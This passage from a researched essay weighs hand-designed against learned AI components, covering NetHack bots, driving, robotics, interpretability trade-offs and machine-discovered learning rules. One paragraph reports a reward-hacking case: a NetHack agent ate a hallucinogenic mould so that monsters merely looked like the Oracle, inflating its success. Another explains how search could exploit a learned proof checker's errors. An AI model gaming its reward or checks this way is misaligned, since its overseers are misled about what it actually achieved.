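The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. ARC Prize reported that people solve all of them, while the best model scored 0.5 percent at the release in March 2026 and 30 percent in July. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's newest model, each with a different harness. A harness is the program that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the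 standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

The first score is the fairer comparison between models, and the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months is what Sutton would expect. But the same model gained another 37 points from software that manages its memory. People presumably designed that software, though it is a general method and contains no knowledge of the games. So a hand-designed component can still greatly improve a frontier model's results if it is a general method. A later model may not need it, just as o3 did without the selection procedure that OpenAI had written for the programming Olympiad.

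### NetHack from 2021 to 2026

NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. The player must go down through about 50 levels, find an amulet and bring it back up. The dungeon is different every time, and death ends the game for good. Winning can take over 100,000 steps.

A 2021 contest compared rule-based and learned programs on the full game of NetHack. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that 483 people registered, that the top three programs were all rule-based, and that the best one's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) put the ratio at over four in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*. Even the best neural entry used a network only for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else.

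The winner, AutoAscend, consisted of strategies such as exploring a level, fighting and emergency healing, with conditions for when one should interrupt another. It ate safe corpses until full, ate stored rations when hungry, and prayed when fainting, but at most once every 500 turns. The team found that these food rules helped a lot, especially for weak characters. A learner has trouble discovering such rules because the penalty for neglecting food comes so late. Vladislav Kurenkov of the Russian institute AIRI, interviewed in Kommersant's *Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ* (2026), says that hunger is still the second most common cause of death among his group's bots, because they neglect food thousands of turns before it matters.

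The rule-based bots won the contest fairly, but it was a poor test of scale because one of the neural baselines trained for less than a day on a single graphics card. AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 was only just above beginner level, while winning human games average about 7 million. An earlier rule-based bot, BotHack, had won the game, but according to *LuckyMera* (2023) it relied mostly on an exploit that no longer works. Piterbarg and colleagues trained larger networks on games that AutoAscend had played and concluded that scaling alone would not close the gap with AutoAscend.

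In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested another way to use hand-written strategies. They wrote 78 skills in Python, such as exploring a level or picking up armour, and let 14 language models choose among them. Each model played with only the skills, with only the game's basic commands, and with both. The table shows averages over the models. "Progress" estimates how close a game came to a win.

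| Actions available | Progress | Deepest level reached | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic commands | 0.69% | 1.19 | $4.35 |
| Basic commands and skills | 1.88% | 2.79 | $1.36 |
| Skills only | 1.98% | 2.88 | $0.59 |

The skills improved play. They also cut the cost by 86 percent, because ordinary code carried out most of the moves. Larger models generally gained more from the skills. Among Meta's Llama models, skills multiplied the depth reached by 1.7 for the model with 3 billion weights and by 3.0 for the one with 70 billion. One would expect the reverse if hand-built help mattered less as models grow. When two small models learned from reward, their average gain in depth was about seven times larger with skills than with basic commands. But each skill covers many moves, so the models with skills could encounter much more of the game in the same number of decisions.

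The skills did not cover every situation. In one game, a guard demanded that GPT-5 drop its gold. No skill did that, so the model used basic commands and then returned to the skills. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the test, but it came nowhere near winning.

GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on 21 September 2026. Kenny (2026), a blogger, reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that the game took 37,140 turns on a public server and was, as far as he can determine, the first recorded win by a language model. In January he had believed that a model could win only with a carefully handcrafted harness, but Astra wrote its own, including helper programs for the tedious parts and a system of files for memory. Kenny neither wrote nor read the code. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that their software-testing company has also won the game.

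Astra needed three attempts, played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters, and could consult the game's source code. The 2021 contest required programs to play every kind of character, so one win doesn't establish how Astra's typical game would compare with AutoAscend's. We also don't know how much the helper programs contributed, because Kenny reports no game without them. But the win does show that NetHack is no longer a game that only people, or bots with an exploit, can win. Like AutoAscend, the winning system used explicit routines, but a model had designed them. People could have understood the routines by reading them, but the win didn't depend on anyone doing so.

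### Self-driving cars

Companies that build driverless cars have kept hand-engineered parts in systems that rely heavily on learning. In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described a design in which a large learned model interprets sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. But the model also has to output explicit descriptions of objects and road layout, and a separate layer checks the proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo also uses detailed maps prepared in advance, as well as laser and radar sensors.

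Tesla went further than Waymo towards a single learned system. In early 2024 it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a network, trained on video clips, that turns camera images into driving controls. Waymo has driven members of the public with nobody in the front seats since 2020. Tesla began its own taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started removing these monitors from some cars in early 2026. This suggests that the more structured design reached reliable driving first, but Waymo also had better sensors and a long head start, so it's hard to attribute its lead to the checks or the maps.

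Rare errors matter much more in driving than in a board game. American drivers have about 1.26 fatal accidents or deaths per 100 million miles, depending on how one counts. If a car drives n miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is safer than the average driver would take around 240 million miles without a death. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles with no human driver and reported about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Less serious crashes are more common, so they give evidence sooner, but after every software change engineers have to ask again whether the car is safe. If they can inspect a check, they can rule out some failures before those failures happen.

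### Robots and the shortage of data

Most factory robots still repeat movements that people programmed. Newer robots combine learned and hand-designed parts. Since 2024, for example, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot has used a learned policy to set the targets for a hand-designed controller, which uses a physical model to calculate the forces on each leg. Many robots with learned policies also keep simple hand-designed controllers at the joints, which correct errors hundreds of times a second.

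The roboticist Ken Goldberg argued in 2025 that learning alone will not produce useful robots soon. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and said that no comparable record exists of hands manipulating objects. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then learning from the data they collect at work, and pointed to Waymo as an example. Rodney Brooks argued the same year that learning succeeded in speech and images only after people had spent decades developing ways to record and store them. He said that nothing similar exists for touch, which people rely on whenever they handle things.

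Those who scale learned policies answer that people can collect the data. In November 2025 the company Generalist reported that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 31 years of recordings, and was adding 10,000 more hours each week. It found that errors on new tasks fell predictably as the data grew. Reaching Goldberg's figure would take nearly 1,700 years at that pace. But the pace could rise, and a model may learn more from an hour of video and movement than from an hour of reading. The company Physical Intelligence reported the same month that its robots improved considerably by practising tasks and learning from human corrections.

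Simulation is the other reply, and it has worked best for walking. A simulator can model a foot pressing on the ground well enough for a robot to learn there and then walk outdoors. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, said in January 2026 that a controller trained this way had replaced over 100,000 lines of its hand-written code. Simulating cloth, cables or a slipping grip is much harder. The evidence so far comes mostly from companies' own tests, so it shows that learned policies are improving with data, but not that they are as reliable as engineered systems.

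### Why exact tools stay hand-built

A proof checker such as the core of Lean is another kind of exception, because a learned replacement could hardly improve on it. The rules of logic are short and exact, and a program that follows them correctly makes no errors that more training data could fix.

A learned checker would also be dangerous when combined with search. If it wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and a model submitted 10,000 false proofs while looking for a true one, the checker would accept about ten. Training the model on the checker's results would make this worse, because it would favour whatever kind of false proof the checker accepts. The attacks on KataGo show how reliably training can find such weaknesses. An exact checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the original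 problem.

Another reason is that exact programs need much less computation. A processor multiplies two numbers in about one step, while a language model with 100 billion weights does around 200 billion operations to produce each token. So it makes sense for the model to decide what to calculate and call an exact program to do it. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (2026) reports that Astra, playing an online game, wrote a helper that called Detour, an existing path-finding library, to search the game's own map files for a route. The article relies on the developer's account of one run in the game's first zone.

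Tools that must be exact don't always have to be designed by hand. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev, a learned system, found faster routines for sorting very short lists, and programmers added them to a standard software library after checking that they were correct.

### Knowing about a domain and focusing on one

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept the bitter lesson but argue that specialised systems will keep outperforming general ones. They distinguish building knowledge of a domain into a system from specialising the system in that domain. They expect that, as compute grows, designers will need to know less about proteins to predict protein shapes, but that a system will still benefit from training only on proteins.

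DeepMind dropped the hand-designed treatment of rotations between AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, but both systems specialize in predicting the shapes of molecules. Limited resources are also a sensible reason to specialize, because a network that must learn unrelated tasks has less capacity for each, and training on one can harm another.

Their appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem is weaker. Under the theorem, no learning method is best on average across all possible problems, most of which have no structure. Real tasks share a lot of structure, which is why training on general text helps a model with medicine. GPT-4 beat Google's medically trained model on exam questions. Whether specialization helps seems to depend on how much the tasks have in common and how much compute each answer may use. Stockfish, for example, needs a small, fast network that only evaluates chess positions.

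Specialisation only partly helps someone who wants understood components. AlphaFold is narrow, but nobody can fully explain its predictions. However, engineers can test a narrow component much more thoroughly than a general one and keep it from affecting anything outside its task.

### Conditions under which general methods win

These cases suggest when to expect a general system to overtake a hand-built one. It won't if the hand-built parts are exact or their assumptions are exactly true, and if their error is small, overtaking them can still take a long time. For example, if a general system's error is 1/C^(1/4) at compute C, it needs 10,000 units of compute to match a hand-built system with a fixed error of 0.1, and 100 million to match one with an error of 0.01. Four conditions make a crossover more likely.

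| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap data or simulation | Self-play in Go, walking robots, vision transformers that needed more images | Supported |
| A clear score | Go and chess, and failures where the score was faulty | Supported for learning from reward, conjectured elsewhere |
| Growing compute | ARC-AGI, and the experiments on built-in structure | Supported |
| Tolerance of rare errors | Driving and proof checking | Conjectured |

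Data matters because extra compute eventually stops helping if it only repeats the same examples. Cornelisse (2026, *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*) trained a network from scratch on Craftax, a simplified dungeon and survival game that runs very quickly on graphics chips. The network reached 71 percent of the maximum return after 20 billion steps. By comparison, the baseline that the NetHack contest organisers supplied had trained for half a billion steps. The data needn't come from simulation, since language models train on text that people had already written.

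A score helps only if a high score means that the system did the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained to find a character called the Oracle in NetHack. The agent recorded an unprecedented 40 percent success rate, but it had learned to eat a hallucinogenic mould that made every monster look like a random other one. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the program counted a success. Language models are less clear evidence for this condition, because their main training rewards predicting the next word, which is only loosely related to what people want from them.

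Growing compute changes both which design is stronger and which is more sensible to use. A developer with a fixed budget might well choose the NetHack skills because they cost less, even if a larger model could perform well without them.

The last condition is the least certain. Waymo's checking layer may be necessary for safety, or the company may keep it only to satisfy regulators or because nobody wants to be responsible for removing it. Testing this would require running the same driving system with and without the layer for enough miles to compare rates of serious crashes, and no company has published such a comparison.

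## Direct measurements of the cost of understood components

Most of the systems that lost to general methods were hand-designed, specific to one task and understood, all at the same time. Their replacements usually differed in at least two of these ways, as Stockfish's network did, so the historical record can't tell us what understanding costs by itself. The two properties do come apart, though:

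| | People understand it | People don't understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | SIFT image features | The transformer architecture |
| Learned | A short list of rules that a program fitted to data | The weights of a deep network |

People wrote every operation in the transformer and could carry out any of them by hand, but nobody predicted from the design what trained transformers would be able to do, and nobody can fully explain why they work better than other networks.

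Replacing SIFT with a deep network changes both whether the component is hand-designed and how well people understand it. To measure how much performance we lose by making a system understandable, we have to compare two learned systems, trained on the same data for the same task, that differ only in how well people can understand them. Researchers have made roughly this comparison with models of tabular data, small language models and image classifiers.

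### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman made the classic claim that simple, interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors. He called this the Occam dilemma. His main evidence compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, and anyone can follow the path to its answer. A random forest consists of perhaps 100 trees, each grown with some randomness in its choice of questions, and predicts by majority vote. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F.

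The forest made fewer errors on all ten of his data sets, and at least halved the error on five. These are six of the ten:

| Data set | Input variables | Error, single tree | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass | 9 | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Satellite images | 36 | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Letters | 16 | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1% | 6.2% |

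The forest barely helped on diabetes, where the inputs are a few medical measurements, but it removed almost two thirds of the errors on digits, where the inputs are raw pixels.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is mostly a myth for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that courts and hospitals should use models that people can understand from the start, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Her alternative, a rule list that a program found in records from Broward County, Florida, is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18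 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts no arrest.

That comparison doesn't hold the training data fixed, because nobody outside the company knows how it built COMPAS. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid ran a cleaner test on records from the same county. A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time, while a more complex nonlinear method was right about 65 percent, the same as COMPAS.

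Medical data give similar results. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted which pneumonia patients would die, using a model that adds up a separate curve for each risk factor and for some pairs of factors. It ranked patients slightly better than a random forest did. Doctors could also see from the curves that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, so learning it would have improved the model's score on past patients. But using the model to decide whom to admit would have sent home people in danger.

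Later studies found similar results. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard simple formula, for medical prediction. They found no average difference in performance in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. Machine learning had an advantage only in the other comparisons. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven interpretable models against seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy.

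Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that Breiman's simple models were weak ones. The usual way to grow a tree is to pick the best next question at each branch and never go back, which can miss a better tree of the same size. She also argues against him using his own observation that very different models often predict equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he got 32 different solutions with about the same error. Rudin argues that if many models are equally good, a simple one is probably among them.

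A short model is most likely to match the best model when the outcome is hard for anyone to predict. No model gets far above two thirds accuracy on the Broward County data, so many models reach the limit, including short ones. A match is much less likely for images, where the best error is near zero and no short function of the pixels comes close. The columns of a table, such as age or number of convictions, are also features that people have already chosen and defined. So Rudin's evidence is strong for tables of meaningful measurements, but it can't be extended to speech, images or text, where most of the gain came from learning the features.

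### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every channel that carries information between layers. Training tends to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many unrelated concepts, so people can't understand individual neurons or weights.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this by training transformers on Python code with almost all the weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily mix concepts.

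To check whether this worked, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction loss.

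The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. The researchers understood the circuit in a demanding sense, since they could predict a failure they had not yet seen.

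With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable ability.

Hardware accounts for part of that inefficiency, as Hooker would expect. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in units built for dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. A program that skipped the zeros in a layer with one nonzero weight in a thousand would need 1,000 times fewer multiplications but would have to use the slower units, so in principle it could run the layer about 60 times faster. Training is harder to speed up, because it also involves calculations in which few of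 the numbers are zero. Gao and colleagues think that even purpose-built chips would run sparse models less efficiently than dense ones, because the chips would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. They don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier.

They also could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this limit and the compute requirements as open problems. The sparse models in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) have about 416 million weights in total, but even the sparsest has about 42 million nonzero weights, or one in ten.

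### How much of a sparse model people understand

Small circuits are an imperfect measure of understanding. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a post by Jacob Drori, mostly reproduces the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But Drori also searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95 percent accuracy, though the sensible version needed only about 10 nodes. In another test, Drori left one type of sentence out of the search. The full model usually chose the right pronoun in those sentences, but many of the extracted circuits almost always chose the wrong one. By removing so many parts, the search can create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. Drori attributes the problem to the search method rather than to sparse training.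 Setting the removed parts to zero instead of to their averages may have made it worse.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one nonzero weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when that weight mattered. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. They accepted the rule only if this recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25 percent. The rule also had to work on text the language model had not seen.

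By the strictest measure, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable short description, compared with 9.6 percent in a sparse model trained on children's stories and 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. About 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best of these models therefore still had no such description. Someone who used 100 times the compute would get a model that people understand much better than a dense one, but they still would not understand most of it.

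### Sparse activity instead of sparse weights

A less demanding method limits how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer, which processes one token at a time, had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could affect the output for any token. To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini describe the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether it was active in new texts. Random guessing would score 0.5.

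The sparse model scored 0.87. A dense model with the same prediction loss scored 0.61, and a dense one with as many neurons scored 0.67, so the improvement came from sparsity, not extra width. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with equal loss. Its sparse layers need about four times as many multiplications if the program skips inactive neurons, which is far less than the penalty for sparse weights. Korznikov and colleagues also trained 35 models of different widths and fitted a formula to their losses. By that formula, a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs only about 2.3 times the width to reach the same loss. They ran all these tests on text simple enough for a small child to follow, and left the attention layers dense.

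Researchers may also be able to understand parts of ordinary models without changing how they are trained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control how an ordinary model makes verbs agree with their subjects. That explains one behaviour, and anyone who wanted to rely on the whole model would have to repeat the work for every behaviour that mattered.

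### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck splits a network in two. The first part predicts concepts that people have named, and the second part, often a simple weighted sum, computes the answer from those concepts alone. A doctor can then see which concepts led to a diagnosis and correct any that were predicted wrongly.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this on knee X-rays, using signs of arthritis such as bone spurs as the concepts, and on photographs of birds, using features such as wing colour. The paper describes the bottleneck models' accuracy as comparable to that of standard networks. On the X-rays the bottleneck models did slightly better, and one version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On the birds, the standard network misidentified the species in 17.5 percent of photographs, while the bottleneck versions did so in 19.9 to 24.3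 percent.

Even these modest losses in accuracy may be underestimates, because a bottleneck can leak extra information about the input. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example in which the true concept labels predicted the right answer only 74.5 percent of the time, but a network's estimates of the same concepts predicted it 95.9 percent of the time. The estimates were fractions whose exact values carried the extra information. A person who read "0.62" as moderate confidence in a concept would misunderstand how the second part of the network used it. When *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) rounded the estimates to yes or no, which blocks most of this leak, a plain bottleneck became substantially less accurate on the birds.

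Some designers recover the accuracy by adding neurons that bypass the concepts, but then people can no longer explain the whole prediction. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids the bypass by training the second part to imitate an opaque network. *AnyBottle* (2026) also learns from an opaque network. Using a small set of concepts, it matched that network's accuracy on most of six image collections, did better on one and came within two points on two others. So the loss of accuracy on these tasks can be close to zero. But developers have to train the opaque network first, and the part that detects the concepts stays as hard to understand as before.

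*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea to a much larger system. The company Guide Labs built a language model with 8 billion weights and a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts between the main network and the output. Other channels carry what the concepts miss. The model's average test scores came within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The company reports that the penalty relative to ordinary counterparts stayed small as compute grew, and that larger versions relied more on the labelled concepts and less on the other channels.

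This is the best evidence that some understanding can be kept as models scale, but it comes from the developer, and that understanding is limited. The layer shows how much each concept contributed to the next token, but not how the main network, which has most of the weights, detected the concept.

### The argument from expert systems

Some people think these efforts can't succeed in principle. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction:

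1. Suppose that people can fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a program of if-then rules like PUFF.
4. But history has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the language model can do.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

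Cheng concludes that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

"Expert system" has two meanings in the argument. In the third step it means any set of readable rules, however large and whoever wrote it. In the fourth it means the programs that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing experts. Those programs failed because people couldn't write down enough rules by hand. An adequate set may still exist, and a machine might be able to find it. Rudin's rule list came from data, with no expert writing any of it, and did as well as COMPAS.

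Cheng could reply that a set of rules large enough to match a language model would be too long for anyone to understand. That is probably true, but the argument would then depend on the length of the rules, and the history of expert systems would add little to it. The reply also assumes that explaining something means listing what it does in every case. People understand game-tree search from a short description of the procedure, without a list of its choices in every chess position. Cheng argues that rules can't capture systems whose variables all affect one another continuously, but the atmosphere is such a system, and meteorologists describe it with a few equations.

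His evidence for the fourth step is also thin. He cites one textbook and concedes that expert systems succeeded in some narrow domains. The rules in those domains captured something valuable, so not all valuable abilities are unexplainable. At most, his argument shows that some abilities can't be fully written as rules.

Cheng also argues that language models can't close the gap by providing the explanations. He says Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from fully explaining itself, and that if a larger model explains it, someone must then explain the larger one. But Gödel's theorem is about what a formal system can prove, and it doesn't stop a program from producing an accurate description of itself. We also don't have to understand the model that proposes an explanation if we can test the explanation, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did when they checked a language model's rules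 on new text.

He cites a weaker, more defensible claim that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. But this claim doesn't specify how many inputs, or whether they matter, so it can't replace measurement.

### The scale of the measurements

| Understood component | Measured cost | Largest scale | What people still can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short models for tables of data | Often none; large for letters and digits | Tables with up to hundreds of thousands of rows | Little or nothing |
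| Sparse weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Most of the nonzero weights |
| Sparse activity | 8 times as many neurons | Five layers, children's stories | Attention layers |
| Concept bottleneck for images | 0 to 7 points of accuracy, more without leaks | Standard image collections | How the network detects concepts |
| Concept layer in a language model | A small penalty, by the developer's account | 8 billion weights | The main network |

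None of these is close to the frontier. Guide Labs used about 6 × 10²² operations to train its model on 1.35 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of 6 × weights × tokens. That is around 1,500 times less than the 10²⁶ operations that Trask gives for current models.

By the figures in Ho and colleagues (2024), better algorithms and more hardware together multiplied the effective compute of leading models by about 12 each year. If sparse weights needed 100 to 1,000 times the compute at every scale, and sparse models benefited equally from new algorithms, a developer using them would be roughly two to three years behind a rival with the same budget. That delay would be crippling for a company in a race but perhaps acceptable to a government that could hold everyone to the same rule. The constant multiplier is a guess, however, because nobody has kept a sparse model interpretable at a large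 enough size to check it.

To compare an understood design fairly with an ordinary one, researchers would train both on the same data at several sizes and spend equal effort tuning each. They would report both the number of operations and the time on real chips, so that readers could tell a flaw in the design from a poor fit with the hardware. If the understood model learned by imitating an opaque one, they would also have to count the compute used to train the opaque one.

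It would also have to measure understanding at every size, because a design could keep its accuracy while becoming harder to explain. Loss and circuit size are not enough. Researchers could write down predictions of how the model will behave on new inputs, including inputs chosen to make it fail, and score those predictions, as Gao's team did informally using long lists as inputs. Guide Labs' matched models come closest to such a comparison because they cover a thousandfold range of compute. But its interpretability measures concern the concept layer and don't test whether people can predict what the main network will do.

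## Whether the record predicts AI systems designed by AI

AI systems now help to design other AI systems. Because learned features replaced hand-designed features, some researchers predict that learned designs will replace hand-designed algorithms. If they are right, people could stop understanding how AI systems learn as well as what they learn. People can still explain the learning procedure of every leading model, because people wrote it.

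### Clune's argument

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, developed this idea two months after Sutton's essay. An AI-GA, or AI-generating algorithm, would be a fairly simple procedure that learns how to produce general AI. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers first try to program an intelligent system by hand. Next they combine hand-designed components with learning. Once they have enough data and compute, they learn the whole system, which usually works better and adapts more easily to new tasks.
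2. The same change has begun in machine learning itself, where programs search for network architectures, training settings and learning rules.
3. The trend will continue, so an algorithm could eventually learn everything that general AI requires.
4. Such an algorithm is possible, because Darwinian evolution is one, and it produced the human mind.
5. An AI-GA could easily use all the compute that becomes available, and Sutton's history favours methods that can.

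The alternative, which Clune calls the manual path, is to discover each building block of intelligence and then combine them all. He lists dozens of candidate blocks and thinks combining them might take an effort like the Apollo programme. He concludes that an AI-GA is more likely to produce general AI first, though he is very unsure. He expects the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term, as SIFT and HOG did in vision before 2012, but he doesn't say when AI-GAs would overtake it.

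The case histories support the first premise for features. Learned features probably outperformed hand-designed ones because there was too much for people to write down. But a learning algorithm can fit on one page, and people have written many good ones, so that explanation doesn't obviously apply to it.

Clune's evidence for the second premise was that automated search had found the most accurate published architectures for two standard image collections. But in 2019 other researchers found that several popular search methods barely beat choosing at random from the same hand-made set of options. People also designed the transformer, which most leading systems now use.

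Evolution shows that a simple process can produce intelligence, but it doesn't show that anyone has enough computation to run such a process. Clune accepts that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and treats finding a version that needs less as an open problem.

Clune also thinks that an AI-GA would have to generate its own learning environments, and that this is the hardest part. No amount of self-play in Go will teach a program to drive or write poetry. And a designer can't just search for whatever scores highest on intelligence, because early candidates would all fail. Clune borrows the example of trying to breed intelligent bacteria by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests. Automated design should therefore succeed first where even weak designs get a useful score.

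### A learning rule discovered by machine

Reinforcement learning provides such a score. An agent, meaning a program that acts in an environment, receives rewards, and a learning rule determines how its network changes in response. People normally write the rule as equations. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead used a second neural network, the meta-network, as the rule, and trained it. In simplified form, the method consists of two nested loops:

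agent: θ ← θ − α × ∇L(θ, η)

rule: η ← η + β × ∇J(θ)

Here θ is the agent's weights, η is the meta-network's weights, and α and β are step sizes. The meta-network computes the loss L that the agent is trained to reduce, and J is the reward the agent then earns. The second gradient runs back through the agent's learning steps to estimate how a slightly different rule would have changed the reward. The rule is useless at first because the meta-network starts with random weights, but it gradually improves as hundreds of agents use it, each in its own environment.

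The DeepMind team first trained a rule on 57 Atari games. In the team's tests, it beat the best published rules on those games, including MuZero's, with a typical score about 14 times that of a human tester. It also did well on games and three-dimensional tasks that were not used to discover it. The team then trained a second rule on the Atari games plus those tasks, 103 environments in all, and tested both rules on other environments. One was NetHack, where an agent using the Atari-trained rule, with no hand-written knowledge of the game, would have come third in the 2021 contest. The same agent trained with an older, hand-designed rule did much worse.

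The search also took surprisingly little compute. Finding the Atari rule took about 600 million steps per game, about as many as three ordinary experiments on the full set of games. The search ran on roughly 1,000 cores of Google's TPU chips for less than three days.

This is the best evidence for Clune's extrapolation, because the machine-made rule beat hand-designed ones on tasks outside its training, and it improved as the number and variety of training environments grew. Progress was fairly quick too. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), by an overlapping team, reported only "non-trivial performance" on Atari for an earlier rule trained on toy environments. But people still designed the two loops, the meta-network and the form of the agents, and chose the environments. Oh and colleagues tested the newer rule on games and simulated worlds,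 so its success is weak evidence about how to train a large language model.

### Language models that write algorithms

Language models can also design algorithms by writing code. *SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this on problems such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once. A language model writes a heuristic, such as a rule for choosing the next city, a computer tests it, and the model tries again, up to 820 times.

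Most earlier systems manage this process with many hand-designed components. They keep a population of programs and ask the model to do narrow jobs, such as combining two programs into one. SimpleEvol gives the model the task and its past attempts, with their scores and errors, and lets it decide what to try next. Zhu and colleagues scored each system's "handcraftedness" by adding the number of components that manage the process, the number of kinds of request it makes to the model, and the logarithm of its total requests. They then ran every system with ten language models and measured how steeply each system's performance rose with the models' scores on standard tests.

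| System | Handcraftedness | Slope, travelling salesman | Slope, vehicle routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |

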